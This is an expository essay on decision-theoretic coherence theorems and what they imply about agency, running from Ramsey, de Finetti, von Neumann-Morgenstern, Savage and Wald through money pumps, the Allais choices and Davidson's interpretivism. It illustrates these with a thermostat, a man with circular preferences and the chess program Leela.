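# Coherence theorems and agency: do they say what an agent is, and how an agent ought to act?

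## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they are unsure of the outcome. Some of its central results, the earliest from 1926, show that if an agent's preferences fit together in certain ways, one can describe the agent as always choosing the option with the highest expected utility. Roughly, this is the option whose possible outcomes are best on average, with likelier outcomes counting for more. Many writers call these results coherence theorems, and some also use the name for arguments that incoherent preferences lead to avoidable losses.

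The dispute is over what the theorems show about agents. Some philosophers have used them to explain what it is to have beliefs and desires, and others to argue that any agent ought to be coherent. Some AI researchers have used them to predict how very capable machines will behave. The theorems start from a set of preferences and do not specify what sort of thing can have preferences.

### Four systems

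We can ask whether a rock, a thermostat, a man with circular preferences, or a chess program is an agent. We can also ask whether any of them does something wrong by being incoherent.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. A similar description fits a rock on a hillside, and so does a utility function that assigns 1 to lying where it is and 0 to everything else. If the rock later rolls downhill, one can rewrite the function so that rolling scores 1. Dennett objected that describing the lectern this way adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew what it would do and chose the beliefs and desires to suit. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in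 *Decision Theory*, made the related point that if every possible pattern of behaviour counts as coherent, the norm of coherence rules nothing out. So it makes little sense to fault the rock for incoherence or to credit it with coherence.

The thermostat is a harder case. Dennett was willing, half in jest, to grant it about half a dozen beliefs (the room is too cold, the boiler is on) and fewer desires. But he pointed out that the same mechanism, attached to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it can hardly have beliefs about heat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a test for when talk of wanting is justified. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and the description "it wants food" unites episodes that no single chemical explanation covers. A plain thermostat has one sensor and one switch, so there is no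 such variety to unite.

Suppose an installer sets a building's thermostat to run the heater below 22 degrees and the cooler above 20. At 21 degrees both run, and they burn fuel working against each other. These settings look incoherent, but the person who loses money is whoever pays the bill, and the installer is to blame.

The man is clearly an agent. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, introduced a Mr. S., who is choosing among three university posts. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship, because in each case the higher rank outweighs a slightly lower salary. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the salary difference between those two is large enough to outweigh the difference in rank. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps,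 Diachronic and Synchronic*, credits Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes with the first influential argument against circular preferences like these. Studies regularly find that real people make circular choices too, according to Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, though it is difficult to separate circular preferences from noise in the choices.

The chess program is a better candidate for an agent than the thermostat, and its incoherence can be measured. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, noted that an opponent's best hope against a strong chess computer is to work out the most rational move, given the rules and goals of chess, and expect the computer to play it. He added that an opponent can do this without claiming that the computer really has beliefs and desires.

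Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, plays chess above human level but is somewhat incoherent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested it on pairs of positions that must have the same value. Leela evaluates a position with a number between −1 (a loss for the player to move) and 1 (a win). Exchanging White's and Black's set-ups should not change this number, and over 400,000 positions the paired evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases. Rotating or reflecting a position without pawns should not change it either, but over 200,000 artificial positions of this kind, the evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a blunder, estimating Black's winning chances at 68% before the move and 0% after it. Eight times as much search reduced the failures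 by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 but did not eliminate them.

Strong play also doesn't show how a player chooses its moves. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of chess research on people and machines, warns against inferring look-ahead or planning from good moves alone, and found only three human studies, out of 38, that measured strategic planning directly. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined the inside of Leela's neural network. Correct solutions to chess puzzles, including immediate checkmates, often appeared in its middle layers but not in the final output, as later layers shifted towards safer play. When the researchers steered the network against that shift, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

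### Preference, utility and loss

To *prefer* Bangkok to Amsterdam is to judge a holiday in Bangkok more desirable than one in Amsterdam. Most philosophers use the word this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, and take the judgement to help explain a choice. Some economists mean only the disposition to choose. The difference matters for the four systems because a thermostat has dispositions but, as far as anyone can tell, makes no judgements.

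*Indifference* is a tie between options that a small improvement to either one breaks. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot if it gains an eleventh. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 essay, contrasts this with a *preferential gap*, which survives such an improvement. A person who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. An observer who sees only one choice between the egg and the album cannot tell whether the person is indifferent or has a preferential gap.

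An *outcome* is a way things may turn out, in the respects the agent cares about. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the outcomes might be staying dry with an umbrella in hand, staying dry with free hands, and getting wet. A *lottery* is an option that yields outcomes with stated probabilities, such as a three-in-four chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of one in Amsterdam.

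*Utility* is a number that measures how strongly an agent favours an outcome relative to others. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and the lottery just described. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff has 5, Bangkok has 4. Both scales represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures, because only the relative spacing of the numbers matters.

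*Expected utility* is the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In symbols, $EU(A) = \sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o)$, where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works this out for the umbrella:

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
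|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility. If the utilities were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it, the outcomes would keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. So a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to settle choices under risk. Decision theorists work out the spacing between utilities from preferences between lotteries, as in the holiday example.

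Leela's evaluations are a kind of expected utility, with a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. When Leela evaluates a position and its mirror image differently, it assigns two expected utilities to what is, in chess terms, the same prospect.

A plan is a *dominated strategy* if some available alternative is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. For example, a traveller who buys a non-refundable ticket when a refundable one costs the same is following a dominated strategy, because the refundable ticket is just as good if the trip goes ahead and better if it does not. To see that this is a mistake, we need to know what the traveller cares about, but we don't need any probabilities.

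### Theorems that describe and arguments that warn

According to a representation theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function (and in some versions a probability function as well) such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. One axiom rules out circular preferences like Mr. S.'s, and another, completeness, rules out preferential gaps. If a person's preferences violate the axioms, the theorem shows only that they cannot be described this way, not that the person will lose anything.

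The warning comes from a different kind of reasoning. Suppose Mr. S. already holds the full professorship and would pay at least a dollar to move to any post he prefers. Someone offers him the assistant professorship in exchange for his own post and a dollar. He prefers it, so he pays. He then pays a dollar to move to the associate professorship, which he prefers to the assistant one, and another dollar to return to the full professorship, which he prefers to the associate one. He is back in his original post and three dollars poorer. By his own preferences, he would have been better off refusing every offer. Such a series of trades is called a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, gives the same kind of example with cups that hold one, two and three lumps of sugar.

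The counterpart for degrees of belief is the Dutch book. Someone who is 60% confident of rain and also 60% confident of no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and return exactly one dollar, so the buyer loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

The arithmetic in these examples is correct, but concluding that the agent is at fault requires further assumptions. One is that Mr. S. acts on his preference at each offer taken singly, even if he can see the whole series coming and could decline the first trade. *There are no coherence theorems* emphasises this point. The claim in its title depends on a narrow definition, under which a coherence theorem would have to prove that any agent not describable as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The essay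 argues that the famous representation theorems do not prove this, and that money-pump arguments are not theorems because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. Other writers use the term "coherence theorem" more loosely.

A warning also makes sense only if there is someone who can be made worse off. The heater and cooler that work against each other waste fuel, but the waste is a loss only because of the owner's preferences. We can write down a utility function for the rock, but nothing would count as making the rock worse off.

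### Three questions about agents

*What makes something an agent?* The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that, in a very broad sense, anything that changes other things is an agent. That would include a rock that dents a car. The standard philosophical sense is narrower and requires the capacity to act intentionally. Barandiaran and colleagues propose an intermediate notion, minimal agency, which requires an entity to regulate its interactions with its surroundings in line with a goal and to maintain itself through its metabolism. A bacterium is an agent by that standard, but Leela is not. None of these definitions mentions expected utility, so anyone who defines agency by coherence has to argue for the connection.

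*Does the class have a sharp boundary?* Dennett imagined improving a thermostat bit by bit, first giving it an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, then enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, then the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. No single addition seems to turn the mechanism into an agent. This does not prove that there is no boundary, since water warms gradually but still boils at a definite temperature. Researchers have since proposed formal measures on which agency comes in degrees.

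*Does being an agent bring obligations?* Being a debtor means owing something, but being tall carries no requirement. If being an agent is like being a debtor in this respect, Mr. S. may be required to make his preferences coherent simply because he is an agent.

The two answers constrain each other. If being an agent meant having perfectly coherent preferences, Mr. S. would not be an agent, so there would be no agent to criticise for incoherence. Anyone who uses coherence both to define agents and to set a standard for how they ought to act has to allow for agents who are not perfectly coherent.

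### What fits, what is rational, what there is reason to do

Calling a system coherent or incoherent may be purely descriptive, as when we say that Mr. S.'s preferences fit no utility function or that Leela gives different numbers to equivalent boards. Predictions are descriptive too. Philosophers usually offer money-pump arguments to show that agents are rationally required to satisfy the axioms, whereas in debates about AI, as *There are no coherence theorems* observes, the usual conclusion is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents *will* satisfy them. That conclusion is a prediction about what engineers and training will produce, and someone can accept the requirement while doubting the prediction.

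A claim about what is rational by the agent's own lights goes further. The standard is the agent's own preferences and beliefs, whether or not those are sensible. Mr. S. fails to meet it if he pays three dollars to end up where he started, because he would rather have kept the money. Buchak compares this kind of consistency with logical consistency among beliefs, which one can check without knowing whether the beliefs are well founded.

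An agent can be coherent without having good reason to act on its preferences. David Hume held, in a passage that Buchak cites, that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Someone with that preference could be perfectly coherent, and most people would still deny that they had any good reason to act on it. Coherence perhaps requires Mr. S. to break his circle, but it does not settle which job he has reason to take. He can break the circle by reversing any one of his three preferences, and each reversal puts a different job at the top.

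The chess program is hard to judge even by its own standards. When Leela's middle layers contain a checkmate but the program plays a safer move, one could say that it failed to act on what it had computed. One could equally say that its final output is its only judgement, in which case the move was poor but didn't conflict with that judgement. Mr. S. is easier to judge because he can say whether he would rather have the post or the post and three dollars.

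## 1926 to 1955: how choices were turned into beliefs and utilities

People show what they prefer by what they say and what they choose. But a choice depends on both belief and desire. A man who takes an umbrella may be nearly certain of rain, or he may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet. We can't work out from his choice alone how likely he thinks rain is or how much he minds getting wet, but if we knew one, we could estimate the other.

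In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a young Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, found a way to measure both a person's beliefs and their utilities from their choices. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that this mattered because ordinalist economists argued that utility is only an order of preference, not a quantity. If they were right, there would be no numbers to average, and telling anyone to maximise expected utility would make no sense. Ramsey replied that choices under uncertainty reveal more than an order of preference.

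### Measuring belief and desire together

Ramsey's method begins with what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one that the agent does not care about for its own sake, such as that a certain coin will land heads. Suppose we offer two gambles to the traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least: Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails, or Amsterdam on heads and Cardiff on tails. If the traveller thought heads more likely, the first gamble would be more attractive, because it would give a better chance of Cardiff. So a traveller who is indifferent between the gambles must think heads and tails equally likely. We can infer this without knowing how much better the traveller thinks Cardiff is than Amsterdam.

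We can now use the coin to measure desire. We assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. If the traveller is indifferent between Dublin for certain and a coin toss for Cardiff or Amsterdam, Dublin has utility 1/2. If he is also indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a coin toss for Cardiff or Dublin, Bangkok has utility 3/4. With further tosses, we can divide the scale as finely as we like.

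Finally, the scale measures belief in other propositions. Offer the traveller Cardiff if it rains tomorrow and Amsterdam if it does not. If this gamble is exactly as attractive as Bangkok for certain, the traveller believes to degree 3/4 that it will rain. In general, suppose someone is indifferent between a middling outcome $m$ for certain and a gamble that gives a better outcome $b$ if $E$ is true and a worse outcome $w$ if it is false. Their degree of belief in $E$ is then

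$$\frac{U(m)-U(w)}{U(b)-U(w)}.$$

This works only if rain tomorrow makes neither holiday better or worse in itself, and only for someone who already weighs gambles, at least roughly, by their expected utility.

Ramsey listed axioms on preferences that would guarantee that such numbers exist, but he only sketched the proof. He wrote that filling in the details would be like working out to seven decimal places a result valid only to two. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, partly blames Ramsey for the later neglect of his theory, and argues that some of its features surpass later work.

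### De Finetti and the sure loss

Ramsey also remarked that if someone's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, a clever bettor could offer them a set of bets that loses them money whatever happens. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the same idea independently and built a theory of probability on it in papers from 1930 onwards.

Suppose a person names a price for every event, and at that price will buy or sell any number of tickets that pay 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. We can treat the price as the person's credence, or degree of belief. De Finetti called a set of prices coherent if no combination of bets at those prices loses money whatever happens. He showed that prices are coherent exactly when they obey the laws of probability: no price is below 0, a certain event has price 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the price of "one or the other"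 is the sum of their separate prices.

For example, suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that a coin will land heads and 0.7 that it will land tails, and these are the only possible outcomes. A bettor sells this person one ticket on each outcome.

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on heads, bought for 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Ticket on tails, bought for 0.7 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
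| Total | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The buyer loses 0.3 however the coin lands, whether or not it is fair. If the credences had been 0.4 and 0.5, the bettor would have bought both tickets for 0.9 and collected 1.

A slightly longer set of bets covers conditional probability. Suppose someone prices a ticket on rain at 0.6 and a ticket on both rain and a cancelled match at 0.2. They also trade a ticket on cancellation given rain at 0.7, with the price refunded if the day is dry. The price of the combination ought to be 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. The opponent sells them ten tickets on rain and ten on cancellation given rain, and buys ten on the combination. The opponent ends up 4 ahead if the day is dry and 1 ahead if it rains, whether or not the match goes ahead. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay introducing these ideas to people thinking about advanced AI, works through a set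 of bets with this structure.

Few sensible people would agree to trade like this. Someone who buys and sells at the same price with all comers will lose to anyone better informed, and losing a dollar may matter more to them than gaining one. The same essay concedes these points and offers a version with apples. The person with credences of 0.6 and 0.7 would give up one apple for a gamble that returns 0.8 of an apple on heads and 0.8 on tails, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04. They lose a fifth of an apple however the coin lands. This version needs no bookmaker, but it assumes that the person multiplies the value of each outcome by a credence, which is part of what a sceptic would want argued.

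De Finetti's standard is also very demanding. A theorem of arithmetic is certain, so the price of a bet on it should be 1, even for someone who has not seen the proof. A mathematician who would bet at 0.9 on a theorem she has not seen proved is therefore incoherent.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann rediscovered Ramsey's idea and, with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, published a simpler version in 1944. They took probabilities as given, as in a lottery with known odds, and measured only desire. Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, pointed out that the 1944 theory does not interpret these probabilities in terms of behaviour.

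The theorem concerns an agent's preferences over all the lotteries that one can make from a finite set of outcomes. Write $L \succeq M$ if the agent finds $L$ at least as good as $M$, and $L \sim M$ if the agent is indifferent. Write $pL + (1-p)N$ for the lottery that yields $L$ with probability $p$ and $N$ otherwise. The axioms are:

- *Completeness*: for any $L$ and $M$, either $L \succeq M$ or $M \succeq L$.
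- *Transitivity*: if $L \succeq M$ and $M \succeq N$, then $L \succeq N$.
- *Continuity*: if $L \succeq M \succeq N$, there is some probability $p$ such that $M \sim pL + (1-p)N$.
- *Independence*: for any $L$, $M$ and $N$, and any $p$ above 0, $L \succeq M$ if and only if $pL + (1-p)N \succeq pM + (1-p)N$.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ that gives each outcome a number such that, for all lotteries $L$ and $M$,

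$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_o L(o)\,u(o) \ge \sum_o M(o)\,u(o),$$

where $L(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ in lottery $L$. The function is unique up to positive scaling and shift: another function $v$ represents the same preferences in this way exactly when $v = au + b$ for some numbers $a$ and $b$, with $a$ above 0.

Parsert and Kaliszyk's *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that the axioms are necessary and sufficient. Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents the result as a classical coherence theorem, a name that other writers dispute. Levine also notes that the outcomes may be whole histories of what an agent sees and does, not just prizes received at the end.

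Once Mr. S.'s preferences no longer run in a circle, we can work out his utilities as we did for the holidays. Suppose he now ranks the full professorship first (utility 1), the associate professorship second and the assistant professorship last (utility 0). We offer him a choice between the associate post for certain and a lottery that yields the full professorship with probability $p$ and the assistant post otherwise, and we vary $p$ until he is indifferent. If he is indifferent at $p = 0.6$, the associate post has utility 0.6.

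The continuity axiom guarantees that a point of indifference exists. Independence lets us use that number in other lotteries. Suppose a lottery offers a 50% chance of the associate post, a 20% chance of the full professorship and a 30% chance of the assistant post. Mr. S. is indifferent between the associate post and the 0.6 lottery, so by independence he is also indifferent between the original lottery and one in which the 0.6 lottery replaces the associate post. The new lottery gives him an overall chance of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2, or 0.5, of the full professorship, and a 0.5 chance of the assistant post.

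In this way, we can reduce every lottery over the three posts to a gamble between the best and the worst. He prefers whichever gamble has the higher chance of the best post, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility. The argument assumes that he cares only about the overall odds, not about how many stages the lottery has. But it doesn't assume that he calculates anything. He maximises expected utility in the sense that his preferences have this pattern.

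People object to continuity when one of the outcomes is terrible. Many would say that $10 isn't worth any risk of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death. Independence is harder to defend this way, because many people's choices violate it.

### Savage's probabilities

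Most choices do not come with known odds. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have good weather records for the region but still has to judge whether they apply today. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage showed how to obtain both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. This was close to what Ramsey had planned, though Savage used different axioms.

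Savage separated *states* of the world, which the agent is uncertain about and cannot control, from *outcomes*, which the agent cares about. An *act* assigns an outcome to every state. For instance, going for a stroll without an umbrella assigns a miserable wet stroll to rain and a comfortable one to dry weather. Savage then defined comparative belief in terms of preference. On this definition, you consider heads more likely than tails if you would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails.

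His best-known axiom is the sure-thing principle. Suppose two acts have the same outcomes whenever some event $E$ does not happen. Then the choice between them should depend only on what they yield if $E$ happens, and replacing the shared outcomes with different shared outcomes should not change it. For example, suppose your meeting will be cancelled if it snows, and you prefer taking the train to taking the bus. You should still prefer the train if snow would only postpone the meeting, provided that in both cases the train and the bus lead to the same result when it snows.

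Savage also required preferences to be complete and transitive. The ranking of outcomes must not depend on the state in which they occur, and which event the agent would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. The agent must prefer some outcome to another, and the states must be divisible so finely that changing an act's outcome on a small enough event never reverses a strict preference. If preferences meet these conditions, there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function up to positive scaling and shift, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

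The theorem requires preferences over some acts that nobody could perform, such as one that results in a miserable wet stroll whether it rains or stays dry. So no record of a person's actual choices, however long, contains all the preferences from which the theorem derives probabilities.

Savage's definition of belief also gives strange results for someone who does not care about anything. A person who is indifferent between all outcomes is indifferent between all bets, and so, by the definition, considers every event equally likely. But they might be quite sure that the sun will rise tomorrow. Savage's axioms exclude such people, but the case suggests that beliefs are not simply a kind of preference.

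### The Allais choices

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choice that many people find natural and that no utility function fits. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives an adapted version with two pairs of options:

| | Option | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | 100% | $1 million |
| | B | 90% | $5 million |
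| Second choice | C | 50% | $1 million |
| | D | 45% | $5 million |

Most people choose A from the first pair and D from the second. We can set the utility of winning nothing at 0 and the utility of $5 million at 1, since the theorem leaves the zero and the unit open. Call the utility of $1 million $x$. If someone prefers A to B, then

$$x > 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9.$$

If the same person prefers D to C, then

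$$0.45 \times 1 > 0.5x, \quad\text{so}\quad x < 0.9.$$

These people's choices are incoherent because they require $x$ to be both above and below 0.9. Turning down the larger average sum can be coherent, since $1 million may improve a life almost as much as $5 million. Someone can coherently choose A and C if they set $x$ above 0.9, or B and D if they set it below. At 0.9, the extra $4 million is worth exactly one-ninth as much as the first million.

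Independence is the axiom that fails. Option C gives a 50% chance of playing A and otherwise nothing, and D gives a 50% chance of playing B and otherwise nothing. Independence requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

The sure-thing principle fails in a version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which someone draws at random:

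| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Option 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Option 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Option 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer option 2 to option 1, and option 3 to option 4. But tickets 35–100 pay the same under option 1 as under option 2, and the same under option 3 as under option 4. Without the column for those tickets, the two choices are identical. People who choose this way often explain that they would not risk ending up with nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain, whereas in the second choice they may well end up with nothing whichever option they pick.

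This explanation makes sense, so the example can be read in two ways. It may show that many people are irrational, or that rationality does not require independence. Later writers built money pumps to support the first reading, and others dispute them. Expected utility theory fails to describe how people choose here on either reading.

### Wald's complete class theorem

The results of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage start from axioms on preferences and do not mention losses. The statistician Abraham Wald started from the requirement to avoid dominated strategies. The 2017 essay presents his theorem, from the late 1940s, as the real argument for weighting outcomes by probabilities, but does not prove it.

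A doctor has a patient with either an infection or an allergy. An antibiotic cures an infection at once but leaves an allergic patient ill for 10 days. An antihistamine cures an allergy at once but leaves an infected patient ill for 10 days. A combined treatment cures either condition in 6 days.

If the infection has probability $p$, the expected number of days ill is $10(1-p)$ with the antibiotic, $10p$ with the antihistamine and 6 with the combined treatment. The combined treatment is at least as good as the antibiotic only if $p$ is at most 0.4, and at least as good as the antihistamine only if $p$ is at least 0.6, so no probability makes it the best choice. It is also dominated by tossing a coin between the antibiotic and the antihistamine, which gives an expected 5 days of illness whether the patient has an infection or an allergy.

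If the combined treatment took only 4 days, it would be the best choice for any $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and neither another treatment nor a coin flip between treatments would dominate it.

Wald's theorem extends this to doctors who can run tests first. A *decision rule* specifies what to do after each possible observation. Its *risk* in a given state is the average loss that it leads to if that state is the true one. A rule is *Bayes* if, for some assignment of probabilities to the states, no other rule has a lower average risk. Wald's result, in its simplest form, has three conditions:

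- there are finitely many states;
- the decision-maker may choose between rules at random, as with the coin;
- the set of risk profiles that the available rules can achieve is closed and bounded, so that losses do not run off to infinity and the rules do not approach a best risk that none of them attains.

Under these conditions, every rule that is not Bayes is dominated by one that is, so every undominated rule is Bayes. Conversely, a Bayes rule is sure to be undominated if it gives every state a probability above zero, but one that gives some state probability zero may be dominated, because it may perform needlessly badly in that state.

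With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions or a weaker conclusion. For example, suppose a statistician estimates the centre of a bell curve of known width by averaging the measurements, and the loss is the squared error. No other rule dominates this one, but it is not Bayes for any probability distribution over the possible centres, only a limit of Bayes rules.

The theorem also assumes that losses are numbers and that the decision-maker averages them over the chances of different observations. In the doctor's case, we had to assume that a coin toss between 0 and 10 days of illness is exactly as bad as 5 days for certain. The theorem supplies probabilities for the states, but not utilities. A decision-maker can also avoid dominated rules without holding any beliefs about the states. A doctor who always follows the hospital's list of undominated treatments acts as if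 some probabilities were correct, but may never have considered what they are.

### The department head's offer

Mr. S., whose preferences among three academic posts form a circle, first appeared in print in 1955. Davidson and colleagues had him choose among a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. They proposed that a choice is rational if the chooser prefers no available alternative to it. Mr. S. cannot make such a choice, because whichever post he takes, he prefers another. This objection to his preferences is different from the one that made him famous.

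They told the story of the trades only after that, and credited it to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. The department head charges $25 for each swap, and the story ends with the offer of a third. At the same price, the third swap would return Mr. S. to the assistant professorship $75 poorer.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson doubts that the 1955 paper meant to prove a sure loss, and suggests that the story only illustrates that Mr. S. would regret any choice. The phrase "money pump" dates from 1965. Whatever the paper's purpose, the trades work only if Mr. S. prefers each new post by enough to pay for it, which merely preferring it does not guarantee.

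He has ordinary reasons for each preference, and other sensible-looking principles also lead to circular preferences. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who always prefers what most people prefer. If a third of the people rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Showing that someone's preferences are circular is also harder than it looks. Mr. S. can choose between only two posts at a time, and he might change his mind between choices. Davidson and colleagues noted that if each choice is itself a preference, we can never discover a person's ranking of three options, because every choice might come from a new, orderly ranking. They therefore suggested treating a preference as a disposition that lasts for a while, and choices as evidence of it. On this view, someone who calls Mr. S. irrational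 is making a claim about his lasting dispositions as well as his choices.

### What has to be there already

The 1955 paper lists examples that satisfy its axioms for a rational ranking, and most of them have nothing to do with reason. They include economic systems ranked by preference, but also cars ranked by price and mountains ranked by height. Mountains satisfy the axioms because, of any two, either one is higher or they are equally high, and no series of mountains, each higher than the last, leads back to the first.

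A simple theorem covers all of these cases. If a ranking of a finite set is complete and transitive, we can give each member a number so that a higher number always means a higher rank. For the mountains, their heights in metres are one such set of numbers.

As pure mathematics, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not need an agent either. We could rank lotteries whose prizes are mountains by the average height of the prize. This ranking satisfies all four axioms, with each mountain's height as its "utility", but it does not show that the mountains or the lotteries want anything. We can use the theorem to learn what a system wants only if we already know that the ranking is the system's own preference. The table below therefore treats each result after the first as it is usually applied, to someone's beliefs, desires or choices.

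| Result | What it assumes about the system beforehand | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for a ranking | Nothing beyond a finite set of items with a complete, transitive ranking of any kind | Numbers in the same order as the ranking |
| Ramsey, 1926 | Preferences between gambles, and at least one proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake | Degrees of belief and utilities |
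| De Finetti, from 1930 | Prices at which it will both buy and sell bets, and a wish not to lose money | The prices obey the laws of probability, or some set of bets loses for certain |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern, 1944 | Complete preferences over all lotteries with known odds | Utilities |
| Wald, late 1940s | A choice between decision rules, and losses that are already numbers | Probabilities for the states, for any undominated rule |
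| Savage, 1954 | Complete preferences over all acts, including ones that nobody could perform | Probabilities and utilities |
| The money pump, 1955 | Circular preferences that last through the trades, and a willingness to pay for each swap | A series of trades that ends in a loss |

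## The 1970s to the 1990s: coherence as a condition of having a mind to interpret

The theorems leave open what sort of thing can have preferences. In the 1970s several philosophers answered that something has beliefs and desires if we can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as largely rational. This view, called interpretivism, makes rough coherence part of having a mind, as well as a standard that minds can fail to meet.

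Donald Davidson, who had helped to invent Mr. S, was one of the founders of this view. He came to it after some years of experiments that puzzled him.

### What Davidson concluded from his experiments

In 1954 Davidson and Patrick Suppes set out to measure people's utilities and degrees of belief by Ramsey's method. Suppes (2006), in *Memories of Donald Davidson*, recalled that neither of them had run an experiment before, so they recruited Sidney Siegel, a graduate student in psychology. Ramsey's method avoided two assumptions made in earlier experiments. Some experimenters had estimated how much people valued money by assuming that people judged the odds correctly. Others had used the same kind of wager to estimate how people judged the odds, by assuming that people valued each extra dollar as much as the last.

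The results roughly fitted the theory, over a narrow range of options. But Davidson explained in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), which collects his papers from 1963 onwards, that he grew sceptical about what they showed. Whenever a choice did not fit, he could find an excuse for it. The subject might have regarded an option as a different one when it appeared beside a different alternative, or might have thought a coin less likely to land heads after five throws.

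In a later experiment, Davidson and Merrill Carlsmith asked people to choose between the same pairs of options, drawn from a small set, over several sessions. The options were too complicated for anyone to remember their earlier choices, and nobody was paid until the end. At first, people sometimes chose $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, and $c$ over $a$. These circles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was almost perfectly consistent. When Davidson pooled each person's choices from all the sessions, and counted the option they chose more often as the one they preferred, there were almost no circles. He could not find a theory to explain this, and gave up experimental psychology.

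These people may have begun with circular preferences and lost them, or they may have had orderly preferences all along and made some mistakes in choosing. Their choices fit both accounts, but Davidson noticed how quickly we settle on the second. He concluded that experiments like his could be treated as tests of decision theory, but that one could just as plausibly assume the theory and use them to test which behaviour is a good sign of preference.

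### Why incoherence needs a background

Davidson compared preference with length. Suppose we lay rods side by side and find that rod A is longer than B, B is longer than C, and C is longer than A. We could conclude that our test is bad, or that the rods stretch and shrink. We could also give up the rule that "longer than" is transitive, but then we could not assign lengths to the rods. So the rule helps give the idea of length its meaning.

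Davidson thought that something similar, though less strict, holds for preference. The 1955 paper had already noted how hard it is to show that someone's preferences are circular. He now doubted that we can say clearly what should convince us that a man has circular preferences at a single time, rather than that he has changed his mind.

The argument rests on how beliefs and desires depend on one another. Suppose a man says "Yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars. His answer shows that he believes there is only if he understands English, heard the question, meant to answer it and wanted to answer truthfully. Each of these conditions involves further beliefs and desires, so we have to attribute many attitudes at once, choosing them so that they make sense together and fit his situation. We can identify a particular belief as a mistake or a particular choice as a lapse only after we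 have done this, which is why Davidson holds that someone who was confused enough would have nothing left to be confused about.

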